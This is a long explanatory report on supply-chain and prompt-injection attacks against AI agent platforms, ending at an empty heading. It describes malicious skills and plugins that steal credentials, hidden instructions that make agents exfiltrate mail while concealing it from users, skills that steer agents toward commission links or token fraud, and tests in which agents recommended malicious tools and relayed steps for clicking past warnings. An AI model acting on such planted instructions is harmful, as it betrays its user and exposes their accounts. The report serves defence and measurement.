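# Attacks on AI agent platforms and their tools, plugins and connected accounts

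## Agent platforms and what an attacker can gain from them

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions such as reading files, sending mail, editing code and making purchases. The model itself only takes in and produces text, and other software turns some of that text into actions. An agent platform consists of this software and the services that supply its add-ons. Personal assistants and programming tools now run on such platforms, and both criminals and security researchers have attacked one part of them after another.

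Larkfield, a firm invented for this example, has nine employees and sells booking software to dental practices. Its AI agent runs on an office computer. The owner has given the agent access to the company mailbox, write access to the code repository, a key to the cloud account that hosts the booking software, and an account in the team's chat.

A customer has complained by email that the calendar shows the wrong time zone. The owner messages the agent from her phone and asks it to find the complaint, fix the fault and tell the team.

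Her message goes to the runtime, the program that runs the model in a loop. The runtime combines its standing instructions, the recent conversation, the owner's message and a description of every tool into one long text and sends it to the model. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file or searching a mailbox. The model responds with a request to search the mail. The runtime runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model makes no more requests.

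The mail search comes from a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to agents. It connects over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before MCP, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate pieces of software (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). The tool server opens the mailbox with an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder use a service without a password.

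The agent next needs instructions for how Larkfield changes its software, so the owner has installed a skill, which is a folder containing a file of written instructions and often scripts. The agent loads the full instructions only when the task seems to call for them. It follows them to edit a file, run the tests, send the change to the repository, restart the service with the cloud key and post a note in the chat. The skill and the tool server's settings came together in a plugin, an installable bundle that the owner had found in a registry, a public catalogue of add-ons. The agent carried out the one request she typed that morning using credentials she had given it weeks before and instructions written by someone she has never met.

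### The main platforms and their registries

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent by the developer Peter Steinberger, made this kind of set-up popular in early 2026. Users message it through Telegram, WhatsApp, iMessage or Discord. Its central service, the gateway, connects users and agents to tools, files and credentials. Interest has fallen considerably since a peak in March, according to Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, shifted its focus to companies, with shared sessions, role-based permissions and stronger sandboxing, which restricts what a program can read, change or contact. Franzen concludes that OpenClaw increasingly has the protections its critics wanted, though users do not necessarily get them by default.

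ClawHub is OpenClaw's registry of skills and plugins. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* describes automated checks and moderators who can hide a release. Under OpenClaw's rules, anyone with a GitHub account of a certain age can upload. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 33,399 skills there in March 2026, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. Authors had created 63% of the June listings in March and April. 78% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment, so there was little visible sign that people had looked at them.

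Tool servers have their own catalogues. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026, and a census by Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135. Commercial directories are larger, and the one run by the Chinese company Baidu has about 45,000 entries, according to *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026). All these numbers overstate what people can use. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from those that run on the user's machine and tried to start each one. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages, and 37.5% never started.

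Programmers mostly use another kind of agent, the coding agent, which works on a repository from a terminal, an editor or a desktop application. The main ones are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four load skills in the same format, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and opened to others that December. Large suppliers now publish skills for their own services. *@skills* (2026) counts 138 from Amazon's cloud division and 92 from Google. Skills written for one agent, including malicious skills, will often work in another.

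Agent Plugins 1.0, a specification published on 6 August 2026, extends this portability to whole bundles. The cloud company Vercel started it, and Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, GitHub and Anysphere (the maker of the coding tool Cursor) helped write it. Google joined on the day of publication. Anthropic, which created both formats that the specification packages, is not among the named backers. A plugin under this standard is a directory with fixed places for skills and tool-server settings, plus a short manifest whose only required fields are a name and the specification version. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins* lists ChatGPT and Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code as supporting these plugins at launch.

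The specification covers only packaging. Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, lists what the specification's maintainers left to each product: registries and updates, approval prompts and sandboxing, and any proof of who published a plugin. Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, defend this on Google's behalf, arguing that an editor, a command-line tool and a managed company platform should give their users different things. That is a fair argument for a file format, but one plugin can then be installed in several products with different safeguards, and its author never has to declare what it needs to access.

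### Add-ons inherit the user's permissions

Add-ons usually run with the permissions of the person who installed them. Larkfield's owner installed her plugin so that the agent could restart a service, but a script in the plugin can probably also read the payroll spreadsheet if it is on the same computer. According to Kraishan, a tool server's code runs with the user's credentials, network position and file system. OpenClaw loads plugins into the gateway's own process, and its *Tool and agent permissions* tells operators to treat plugins and skill folders as trusted code. Codex's sandbox applies to the whole session. A user therefore cannot give one plugin network access and deny it to another, according to an independent blog post, *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*.

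Some tool servers run on their supplier's computers, where they cannot read the user's disk and get only what the agent sends them and what the user's token allows. About 36% of the version records in Kraishan's census declare a remote address for such a server, while 73% declare a package to install (some declare both). A tool's access also depends on the runtime. Li and colleagues point out that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the local user's full rights in Claude Code, which has since added isolation modes. OpenClaw can confine its tools to a container, but by default it runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this default as intentional for a machine with one trusted operator.

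ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier and stricter design that OpenAI offered from 2023 until April 2024, ran entirely on their suppliers' servers. They share only their name with today's bundles. Each came with a manifest of permitted operations, and OpenAI reviewed it before publication. Few developers or users adopted them. Skills have no binding manifest, which Li and colleagues consider the deeper problem. A runtime can put a skill in a sandbox, but because the developer never had to state what the skill needs, neither the user nor an auditing program can judge whether the sandbox is restrictive enough. Users also tend to approve a skill once, at installation, and that approval covers whatever the skill does later.

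Estimates of how many add-ons use this freedom depend heavily on what is measured. Xiong and Zhang found signs of privileged actions in 85% of the ClawHub skills they could read. That figure is an upper bound, because their detector searched for text patterns and could be triggered by just a web address or a block of shell code. The security firm ESET, which offers a skill scanner, reports that 23% of the skills it analysed run commands for the user and 33% communicate over the internet without limits. Most of these were harmless in their current version. Useful skills need such powers, so simply refusing them is rarely an option.

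### Instructions and data arrive as the same kind of text

A language model receives its owner's request, skills, tool descriptions and outside material, such as a customer's complaint, as one run of text. It has no equivalent of the separation that a well-built database program keeps between its programmer's commands and what a stranger types into a form. Runtimes can label the passages and developers can train models to distrust outside material, but these measures only reduce the chance that a model will follow instructions in that material, without eliminating it.

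Prompt injection, in which an agent treats text from an outsider as an instruction, takes advantage of this. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads while working, such as a web page, document or email. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, a security vendor's risk assessment, describes a user who asks for a summary of a topic for social media. One of the search results contains hidden instructions, which could lead the agent to read secrets from the machine and publish them in the post.

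Controls on who may talk to the agent do not prevent this. On most chat channels, OpenClaw answers an unknown sender with a pairing code and ignores the message, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. A stranger therefore could not give Larkfield's agent orders by messaging it directly, but anyone can send mail to Larkfield, and the agent reads it.

Add-ons give attackers a second way in. The runtime passes the descriptions of a server's tools to the model, so a hostile author can hide instructions in them. MCP defines the inputs each tool accepts, and Li and colleagues say it preserves part of the boundary between instructions and data. A skill, by contrast, consists entirely of instructions, so a malicious step has the same form as the legitimate steps around it.

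Platform makers are fairly open about the risk of prompt injection. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* guide advises plugin developers to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers. OpenClaw's developers rank the model last among their defences, after controls on who may speak to the agent and where it may act. They write that most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." If a report demonstrates prompt injection without a breach of another control, they close it as not a vulnerability.

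Such an agent can become a confused deputy, an older computer security term for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. The outsider needs no password, because the deputy already has access. Larkfield's agent would become one if a sentence in a customer's email led it to copy files from the cloud account. Tool servers can also be confused deputies. Kraishan searched for servers that take a credential from the caller and pass it on to another service, and notes that the other service then records the action under the credential owner's name.

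### What attackers want

Credentials are the most useful thing to steal, because an attacker can use them to get most other things. ESET found a weather-forecast skill that hid an infostealer, malware that collects secrets and sends them to the attacker. This one stole session tokens and keys for online services. The ClawHavoc campaign of February 2026 also targeted credentials, and Li and colleagues counted at least 1,184 skills used in it.

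Some attackers skip that step and take money directly. One skill in ESET's collection charged users for each use while displaying a notice that the feature was still under construction. Another product gives the agent a credit card with a spending allowance. ESET reports no theft through it, only the risk that its author could redirect the purchases. Attackers can also make money from a victim's computing power. A group of supposed debugging skills installed a cryptocurrency miner and stole keys that give access to remote computers. ESET thinks those skills were partly an experiment, since they tried to connect to machines on the local network rather than to an attacker's server.

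An agent also collects data worth stealing. By default, an unsandboxed OpenClaw agent with the session tools can read the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway, including those of other users. With the messaging tool, it can write to people on all the connected channels, so an attacker who controls the agent can send messages as the user without needing the account password.

The last aim is persistent access. Agents keep memory files and settings from one session to the next, and Li and colleagues treat poisoning these as a separate threat because the harmful instruction can return after the original skill has finished running. OpenClaw's agents can also create scheduled jobs that continue after the conversation ends. Extortion has so far been mostly confined to research. Researchers ran live ransomware through a skill in December 2025, but ESET had seen no criminals do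 this after scanning more than 60,000 skills.

### What Larkfield's four grants expose

| Grant | What the agent needs it for | What an outsider could reach through it |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Finding complaints and answering them | Contracts, invoices and customers' details; password-reset messages from other services; the power to write to customers and suppliers in the firm's name |
| Code repository, with write access | Correcting faults | The source code; passwords that someone once saved in it; a way to alter software that dental practices rely on |
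| Cloud key | Restarting the service | Patients' bookings and the backups; rented computers at Larkfield's expense; the power to delete everything or to create further keys |
| Chat account | Telling the team what changed | Internal conversations and shared files; a familiar name from which to ask colleagues for more |

The right-hand column is based on broad permissions, which are the easiest to set up. A cloud key that could only restart one service would expose very little, and requiring a second person to approve each repository change would stop an attacker from using the repository to reach the dental practices. Mailbox access is harder to restrict because the agent has to read messages from strangers to find complaints.

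An attacker can also do more with the grants together than with each one separately. Anyone who has the email address can send the agent text, and if the agent follows instructions in it, the other three grants let it carry them out. A password-reset message in the mailbox can also open an account that the owner never connected to the agent. For the time-zone complaint, the agent needed only one email, one file, one restart and one chat message, but it had access to nearly everything the company owns.

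## Malicious add-ons in public registries

Larkfield's owner found her plugin by searching a registry. Its page showed a name, a description, a download count and perhaps a badge from a security scan. A thief who wanted her cloud key could have copied the name and description from a real plugin and inflated the download count. In 2026 several groups of criminals used similar methods against other people.

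The malicious add-on campaigns used different malware but followed similar steps. The attacker publishes an add-on and copies the name, documentation or entire code of a well-known project to make it look trustworthy. A person browsing the registry or an agent looking for a way to finish a task must then choose the add-on. It then runs with its user's permissions, so the attacker doesn't need to exploit a software flaw. Finally, the attacker steals secrets, usually with an infostealer.

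Most public knowledge of these campaigns comes from companies that sell protection against them. These companies have published file fingerprints, server addresses and dates that others can check, but they know much less about how many people the attackers reached.

### ClawHavoc on ClawHub

OpenClaw acknowledges that attackers targeted ClawHub immediately after its launch. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) dates the first malicious skills to 27 January 2026. Most of these posed as cryptocurrency trading tools. A much larger batch between 31 January and 2 February brought the total to 386, of which a single account had published 354.

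The skills came with professional-looking documentation, 500 to 700 lines long in the early ones, that said the skill needed another program to work. That program was the malware, so users infected their own computers by following what looked like normal setup steps. An agent could make those steps more convincing. According to the security firm Trend Micro, agents that had loaded one of these skills told their users that the program was required, and a dialog box then asked for the computer's password.

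Another security firm, Koi (2026), checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It found 341 malicious ones and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Cryptocurrency tools were the largest group, with 111 skills, followed by YouTube tools, with 57. Another 29 were typosquats that used misspellings or variants of the name of ClawHub's command-line tool, and 28 claimed to keep the user's software up to date. Koi wrote the report in the voice of an OpenClaw bot and ended it by offering its own scanning skill.

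On Macs, the fake prerequisite installed Atomic Stealer, which its makers rent out over Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, SSH keys (used to log in to remote computers) and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Koi and Trend Micro both identified the Mac malware as Atomic Stealer, but OpenSourceMalware examined a Mac program from the same server and thought it was probably a new strain of another infostealer, NovaStealer. Windows users got a trojan that could record their keystrokes.

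Six of the skills Koi found were not part of the main campaign, and three of those did not rely on a fake prerequisite. Two of the three were working prediction-market tools that gave the attacker remote control of the computer when someone used them for an ordinary search. The third posed as a weather tool and sent out the agent's configuration file, where OpenClaw users keep keys.

Koi continued scanning as the registry grew, and by 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The new ones included fake security scanners. Koi's total covers every malicious skill it found, whereas Li and colleagues' figure of at least 1,184 covers only ClawHavoc, so the two figures do not show a trend over time.

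These attacks required little expertise. OpenSourceMalware saw no evidence that anyone was scanning uploads to ClawHub, and its team found a first malicious skill within minutes. Many of the malicious skills had the harmful instruction in plain text in the opening paragraph. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber response team, reported on 4 February that OpenClaw's developers had admitted they could not review so many submissions in time (*Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware*, 2026).

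Within days, OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, to automatically scan every skill when it is published and again each day. The daily scans can catch skills that become malicious after publication. ClawHub approves skills that VirusTotal classifies as benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. By 9 February, VirusTotal had analysed more than 3,016 skill packages, according to its *February 9th, 2026* (2026). OpenClaw said the scans would miss some attacks, particularly those written as ordinary-language instructions to the agent.

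### Skills that got past ClawHub's new checks

Some attackers kept using the same method. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and described five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. One account published two of them on 17 May, aimed at users of the charting service TradingView. Both had the same kind of fake prerequisite as the ClawHavoc skills, but used a different server and a different Mac infostealer. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. Palo Alto Networks now also sells Koi's security product, so its report and Koi's are not fully independent.

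A third skill, which VirusTotal had rated clean, delivered Atomic Stealer from ClawHavoc's original server. That server was still supplying malware to new skills more than three months after researchers first published its address.

The last two skills made money without stealing passwords. One presented itself as an adviser on overseas banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any financial question, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server, then recommended products from it through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list even after users had installed the skill. A user would have taken these recommendations for the agent's own advice.

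The other skill had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator bought first, at the lowest price, and could sell later to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 calls this fraud but does not say how much anyone lost. A malware scanner has little to find in either skill, because the harm comes from the agent serving someone other than its user.

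OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. In June it added another scanner, made by NVIDIA, that looks for hidden instructions and similar risks. Every skill now has a card that describes what it does and where it came from.

### FakeGit and recommendations by agents

FakeGit is older than agent skills. For years its operators have copied or invented software projects on GitHub and attached a malicious download to each one. In spring 2026 they also began offering skills and tool servers.

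*AgentBaiting* (2026), published on 20 July by Island, a company that sells a secure browser to businesses, counted about 7,600 malicious repositories. Around 1,400 were related to AI, and more than 800 of those posed as skills or tool servers. New AI-related repositories peaked in April at nearly 300. The operators used about 6,600 GitHub profiles, so banning one account would usually remove only one repository.

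Many of the fakes offered to connect an agent to services that companies use, such as Gmail, Databricks, Jenkins and Docker. Users who followed the installation instructions downloaded an archive and ran its contents, which started a program called SmartLoader. SmartLoader set itself to run again after a restart, then installed an infostealer called StealC. The promised tool server did not have to work or even exist, because the computer was infected before the user could try it.

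Island also found more than 600 listings for these repositories outside GitHub, in public catalogues of skills and tool servers including LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market. Some catalogues reproduced the attackers' installation instructions along with the malicious link. Island could not tell whether the attackers had submitted the listings or the catalogues had collected them automatically, with no extra work by the attackers.

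Island then tested whether agents would find the repositories without anyone giving them a link, a risk it calls AgentBaiting. Researchers asked Claude Code for a free skill that helps with cinematic prompts. Claude Code searched the web and opened one harmless repository and one malicious one. It recommended the harmless one but offered the malicious one as an alternative and repeated the attacker's installation steps, including how to click past a security warning. In other runs, it inspected the malicious repository more closely and refused to recommend it. When asked for a free Walmart tool server, Gemini recommended a malicious one first. ChatGPT listed the same server among three options and called it the best place to start.

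The tests are a small demonstration. Island does not report how many times it ran each request, so the failure rate is unknown, and a request for a free tool in a narrow category may have few legitimate options. In all three examples, the agent gave the user a link or instructions and left the installation to them. Island reports no victims who reached the malware through an agent. Still, people who ask an agent to find a tool are likely to assume that it has done some checking, and the agent did not check enough in these tests.

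### Look-alike skills on skills.sh

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attack on users of two AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use, in which the agent could carry out the harmful step itself. The attack came through skills.sh, an open directory of skills run by Vercel.

On 2 July 2026 someone copied Paperclip's entire source code into a GitHub organisation with a very similar name. By 5 July skills.sh was listing the skills from this copy, which were still identical to the originals, and one already showed 2,264 installs. The attacker added malicious setup instructions on 11 July. That day the skills reached eighth place on the site's list of trending skills, with 46,600 displayed installs across six of them. A reviewer could have correctly approved the skills in the first week, but that approval would not have covered the instructions added a few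 days later.

The malicious instructions were in a setup document that the agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. An agent that followed them downloaded and ran a program that searched more than 100 places on the computer for credentials. Its targets included cloud keys, SSH keys and the settings of AI coding tools. On 30 July the attacker added another trigger, which started the malware whenever someone installed the copied software.

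The attacker also tried PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, with much less success. Amazon's scanning service and the researcher Kamil Mańkowski reported one malicious package less than two hours after it appeared on 13 July. Mańkowski reported a second on 20 July, within an hour of its appearance. Meanwhile, the skills kept trending. Zenity came across them late on 1 August, three weeks after they had turned malicious, while scanning a large batch of skills for a conference talk.

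### TrojanPony

TrojanPony also began in July, but the security firm AIR Security first reported it publicly on 26 November. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarises AIR's findings. The attacker copied popular skills and plugins for coding agents, such as ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills, and offered some copies as improved versions.

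Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the copies did everything the originals did, but also contained a Windows program that installed a trojan called MopsStealer. One skill ran this program during installation, and another ran it every time the agent used the skill. The trojan remained after a restart and could download further components, including one that steals credentials. ClawHavoc's victims had to download an extra program, which might have made a wary user stop. The TrojanPony skills required no such step and worked as expected, so users had little reason to investigate them.

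The attacker's original account had disappeared by the time AIR published, but AIR still counted 487 public repositories containing the malware. Of these, 413 were forks of the fake skills, which are copies in other users' accounts that can remain after the original is deleted. Another 20 repositories belonged to a real developer whose stolen access token the attacker had used to add the malware. The attacker had also moved on to other bait in November, including AI desktop applications and a supposed PC version of the game *GTA VI*.

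Skills were probably a small part of the operation. On 7 December, the security firm Socket reported that more than 3,500 GitHub repositories were spreading the same malware through fake software downloads (Baskin, 2026, *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads*).

### How attackers faked popularity

To rank or choose among tens of thousands of add-ons, registries and their users tend to rely on stars, comments, downloads and familiar names. Most ClawHub listings have no stars or comments, so a few of either can make an add-on stand out.

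Faisal (2026) reports in *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* that five of the attacker's repositories appeared on GitHub's trending page with a combined 2,482 stars. One went from 175 to 567 stars in a week. AIR suspects that the attacker bought many of the stars or produced them with stolen accounts, but has not confirmed this. FakeGit's copy of a well-known collection of Claude skills had only 63 stars, compared with more than 67,000 for the original, but that was enough to make it look established to someone who did not compare the two.

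On ClawHub, the main ClawHavoc account published 28 versions of one updating tool and dozens of copies of other tools, so a search was more likely to turn up one of them. Some of the account's skills ranked among the registry's most downloaded.

Attackers also exploited the reputations of real developers. One FakeGit profile had a name one character different from an established developer's and closely copied the rest of that developer's profile. In *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware* (2026), a developer who writes as Orchid describes finding a complete copy of one of their own projects on GitHub. The copy listed Orchid as a contributor, had a link to an archive added to its description, and appeared in Bing results for the project's name. The repositories Orchid found resemble FakeGit's, although Orchid does not connect them to it.

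Security badges can mislead in the same way. The skills.sh page for the fake ponytail showed passes from three scanners. According to Faisal, the skill passed because the scanners checked its written instructions but not its accompanying program files. An incorrect badge is probably the most harmful of these signals when they are wrong, because the users who look for badges are the ones trying to be careful.

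### How long removal took

Vercel and GitHub took down the skills, listings and repositories in the Paperclip campaign within 12 hours of Zenity's report. By then the skills had been malicious for about 22 days, so nearly all of the exposure came before the report.

ClawHub was slower to act on other reports. In early February, OpenSourceMalware contacted ClawHub's administrators and Peter Steinberger several times by email and on social media. Most of the skills were still online when Steinberger replied, and OpenSourceMalware took his answer to mean that the team would not remove them. ClawHub later deleted the main account and has since removed the early campaigns' skills or marked them as malicious.

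It is harder to excuse that anyone could still download the third of Unit 42's five skills in mid-May, because the security firm JFrog had described it publicly in March. GitHub was also slow to respond when Orchid reported two malicious repositories. It had not replied after two weeks, and its message saying that it had removed them came a month later. The fake ponytail skill was still on skills.sh on 29 November, three days after AIR published its report, with its install command and its three passes.

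Removing the listing also solves only part of the problem. Zenity warns that copies of the malicious instructions may remain in other repositories, in catalogues and on users' machines. AIR advises TrojanPony victims to wipe the computer and replace every credential it held, using a different device. Island adds that changing passwords is not enough after a StealC infection, because the malware also steals active login sessions. A firm like Larkfield would have to replace the mailbox token, the cloud key and the repository and chat credentials, then check what someone might have done with each.

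### Download counts and actual losses

Reports on these campaigns often lead with very large numbers. None of those numbers is a count of victims.

| Published figure | What it counts | Why it differs from the number of victims |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 7,000 downloads | Skills from the main ClawHavoc account | One person could download several copies, and a victim also had to install the fake prerequisite |
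| More than 14 million downloads | Files attached to about 200 FakeGit repositories | It includes repeat and automated downloads, and it leaves out thousands of repositories with no public count |
| More than 1.7 million installs | The look-alike Paperclip skills on skills.sh | It adds up several skills and includes installs from before they turned malicious |
| 487 repositories | Places where the TrojanPony malware was still available | It says nothing about how many people downloaded from them |

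Island measured FakeGit's 14 million downloads across the wider operation and does not say how many came from repositories posing as skills or tool servers. The three most downloaded examples it names are a tool for reading web pages, a résumé reader and an image generator.

On skills.sh, several of the malicious skills each showed close to 300,000 installs. People may have installed the whole family together and the site may have counted each skill separately, in which case there would have been closer to 300,000 installations than 1.7 million. Even that would be an upper limit on victims, because for most of July the malware ran only if the agent opened the setup document or someone ran the copied software, and many users may have done neither. Zenity says it does not know how many people the attack affected, and no one has published evidence on whether the attacker inflated the counter.

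Losses are almost entirely undocumented. None of these reports gives the amount of money stolen or the number of computers infected, and Faisal notes that the number of TrojanPony infections is unknown. Researchers have established that the malware worked and that its servers were live. Zenity, for example, ran the Paperclip skills in a test environment and watched the malware collect credentials. The lack of loss figures is only weak evidence that little was lost, since a person whose wallet is emptied may never connect the theft with a skill they installed weeks earlier.

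Some indirect evidence suggests that the attacks made money. Attackers pay hundreds of dollars a month to use Atomic Stealer, and ClawHavoc's server was still supplying new skills months after the campaign was exposed. An operator earning nothing would probably have stopped paying, though the server may well have served other campaigns too.

The clearest individual victim is the developer whose token the TrojanPony attacker used. The attacker added malware to 20 of the developer's repositories, including one with about 3,300 stars, and set up an automated job that sent stored secrets to a Telegram chat. AIR also reports an attempt to read secrets belonging to the developer's organisation. It is not publicly known whether the attacker first got the token through a fake skill.

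## Counting and detecting malicious add-ons

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about one in eight to about one in 600. Koi's first audit of ClawHub found that 11.9% of the registry's skills were malicious. By mid-February the share had fallen to 7.7%, because the registry had grown even faster than Koi's count of malicious skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), from the security firm Snyk, reports 76 confirmed malicious skills among 3,984, or 1.9%. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from a university team, reports 157 confirmed among 98,380, or 0.16%.

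| Count | Where and when | What a skill had to do to be counted |
|---|---|---|
| Koi: 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) | ClawHub, early February 2026 | Koi judged it malicious, in 335 cases because it belonged to one campaign |
| Koi: 824 of about 10,700 (7.7%) | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | Koi judged it malicious as it continued scanning |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues: 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) | ClawHub, including deleted skills, 3 February 2026 | A scanner flagged it and a person confirmed a harmful payload |
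| Liu and colleagues: 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | It misbehaved in a test run and two reviewers agreed that this was deliberate |

All four figures are for skills. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out tool servers, which work differently.

### Why the shares differ

Most of the gap between the top and the bottom of the table is due to differences in which registries were sampled and when. Liu and colleagues collected their skills in January from two catalogues that index GitHub projects, when the ClawHavoc uploads to ClawHub had barely begun. Koi examined ClawHub in the middle of that campaign. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills in about 2,500, or 0.24%, which is close to the rate Liu and colleagues found.

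Koi and Snyk examined the same registry within days of each other, yet their results differ sixfold. Snyk counted only skills that a person had checked, and its team ran out of time before checking everything its scanner had flagged, so its figure of 76 is best read as an unfinished count. The scanner reported a critical problem in 534 skills, or 13.4%, and Koi's count of 341 falls between those two figures.

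Copies inflate all the ClawHub figures, because attackers can raise the share of malicious skills considerably by uploading the same one many times. Snyk counted a malicious skill again whenever someone republished it under a new name or account, and found that one party had produced more than 40 skills from the same pattern. In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered 597 publicly reported malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 remained after they removed identical copies.

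Much larger percentages are usually for skills that a scanner flagged. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March the registries' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The team took 2,887 flagged cases that had a GitHub project around them and compared each skill with the project's code and documentation. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is a percentage of flagged cases, so it isn't comparable to the shares in the table. The method could also clear some real attacks, since the malicious Paperclip skills came with a complete copy of the genuine project.

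Some figures have changed meaning as other sources repeated them. Snyk also counted 1,467 skills with at least one issue of another severity, such as careless handling of passwords. Wang and colleagues cite these as 1,467 malicious payloads. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) quotes Cisco's statement that ClawHavoc's 800-odd skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub. That would put the registry at about 4,000 skills, far fewer than Koi counted.

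People don't install skills at random, so these shares don't measure the chance that a user's next skill will be malicious. In February, Snyk found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. But popularity was poor protection by July, when the look-alike Paperclip skills were on the site's trending list.

### How Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 skills

Liu and colleagues published the most careful of these counts in February 2026. They called a skill malicious if it stole credentials, sent data out without permission, ran code from elsewhere, took more access than it needed, manipulated the agent or hid some of its functions. The behavior also had to look intentional, since a careless programmer can write a skill that does several of these things by accident.

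The team first did a static screening, examining the files without running them. They wrote 14 patterns based on known attacks and searched each skill's scripts for them. For the written instructions, they also used a language model, because the same harmful instruction can be worded in many ways. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4% of the collection.

The team then ran every candidate in an isolated container stocked with decoy API and SSH keys. They ran each skill three to five times with different inputs, for up to 60 seconds each time, and recorded its network traffic, file access and system calls. Sending a decoy key to an outside server was evidence that a skill was malicious. The tests found suspicious behavior in 762 candidates.

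Two of the authors independently reviewed the logs and code of all 762 skills. They confirmed only the 157 that both considered at least probably malicious. Most of the 605 they rejected were legitimate programs with good reasons for behavior that looks suspicious, such as password managers and network security testing tools. The registries later removed all 157. The paper treats the removals as independent confirmation, but they are somewhat weaker than that because the maintainers had received the authors' evidence.

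The 157 skills contained 632 separate problems, of which 84.2% were in the written instruction file, 8.5% were in scripts, and the rest were in settings and other files. The most common problem was an instruction to download and run outside code, which is a fairly conventional attack. Although most of the problems were in written instructions, only about a third of the 632 were attempts to manipulate the agent, hide instructions from the user or leak the agent's data through its instructions. For example, one email skill included instructions for the agent to copy every message to an outside address and not to mention it to the user.

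One actor produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills, or 54.1%. Each impersonated a different brand, and all 85 shared the same 26 lines of text, including a promise that the user's credentials would never be sent anywhere. Any average over the 157 therefore partly reflects this one actor's work. Without those 85, the share of malicious skills would be about 0.07%.

### Why 0.16% is a floor

Liu and colleagues ran only the skills that matched one of their patterns and assumed the other 94,093 were probably harmless. They expected the test runs to miss some attacks. To estimate how many, two researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates the team had not confirmed.

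They judged that 1.9% of the sample were real attacks that the sandbox had missed because they needed more than one session to work. Another 4.9% were legitimate security tools. The remaining 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds, such as code that waits for a certain date or runs only on certain computers.

If the 1.9% rate holds for all 4,130 skills, about 78 more are malicious and the overall share rises to 0.24%. Counting every skill with a dormant trigger as malicious would raise the share above 4%. The paper's appendix calls this group "dormant malware", but that is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The 4,130 include the 605 skills that reviewers had rejected after a suspicious run, most of which were benign, according to the paper. Those benign skills alone would make up more than 7% of the group, yet the sample found only 4.9% harmless. Holzbauer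 and colleagues' results also suggest that most flagged skills are harmless.

Other evidence suggests that the pipeline missed many malicious skills. Wang and colleagues could still obtain 57 of the 157 skills, and when they ran the published pipeline on them, it detected only 6. It also detected only 9 of the 100 distinct malicious skills from ClawHub. These results cast little doubt on the original 157, which people had confirmed by hand.

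In their own count, Wang and colleagues scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries, and their reviewers confirmed 400 (0.27%) as malicious. On ClawHub alone the share was 0.6%. The platforms had not yet confirmed these reports when the paper appeared, and the reviewers generally judged the skills by reading them. But two teams using different methods and mostly different registries both found a few malicious skills per thousand, which is probably the best available estimate for a large collection outside a mass-upload campaign.

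### Three ways to examine a skill

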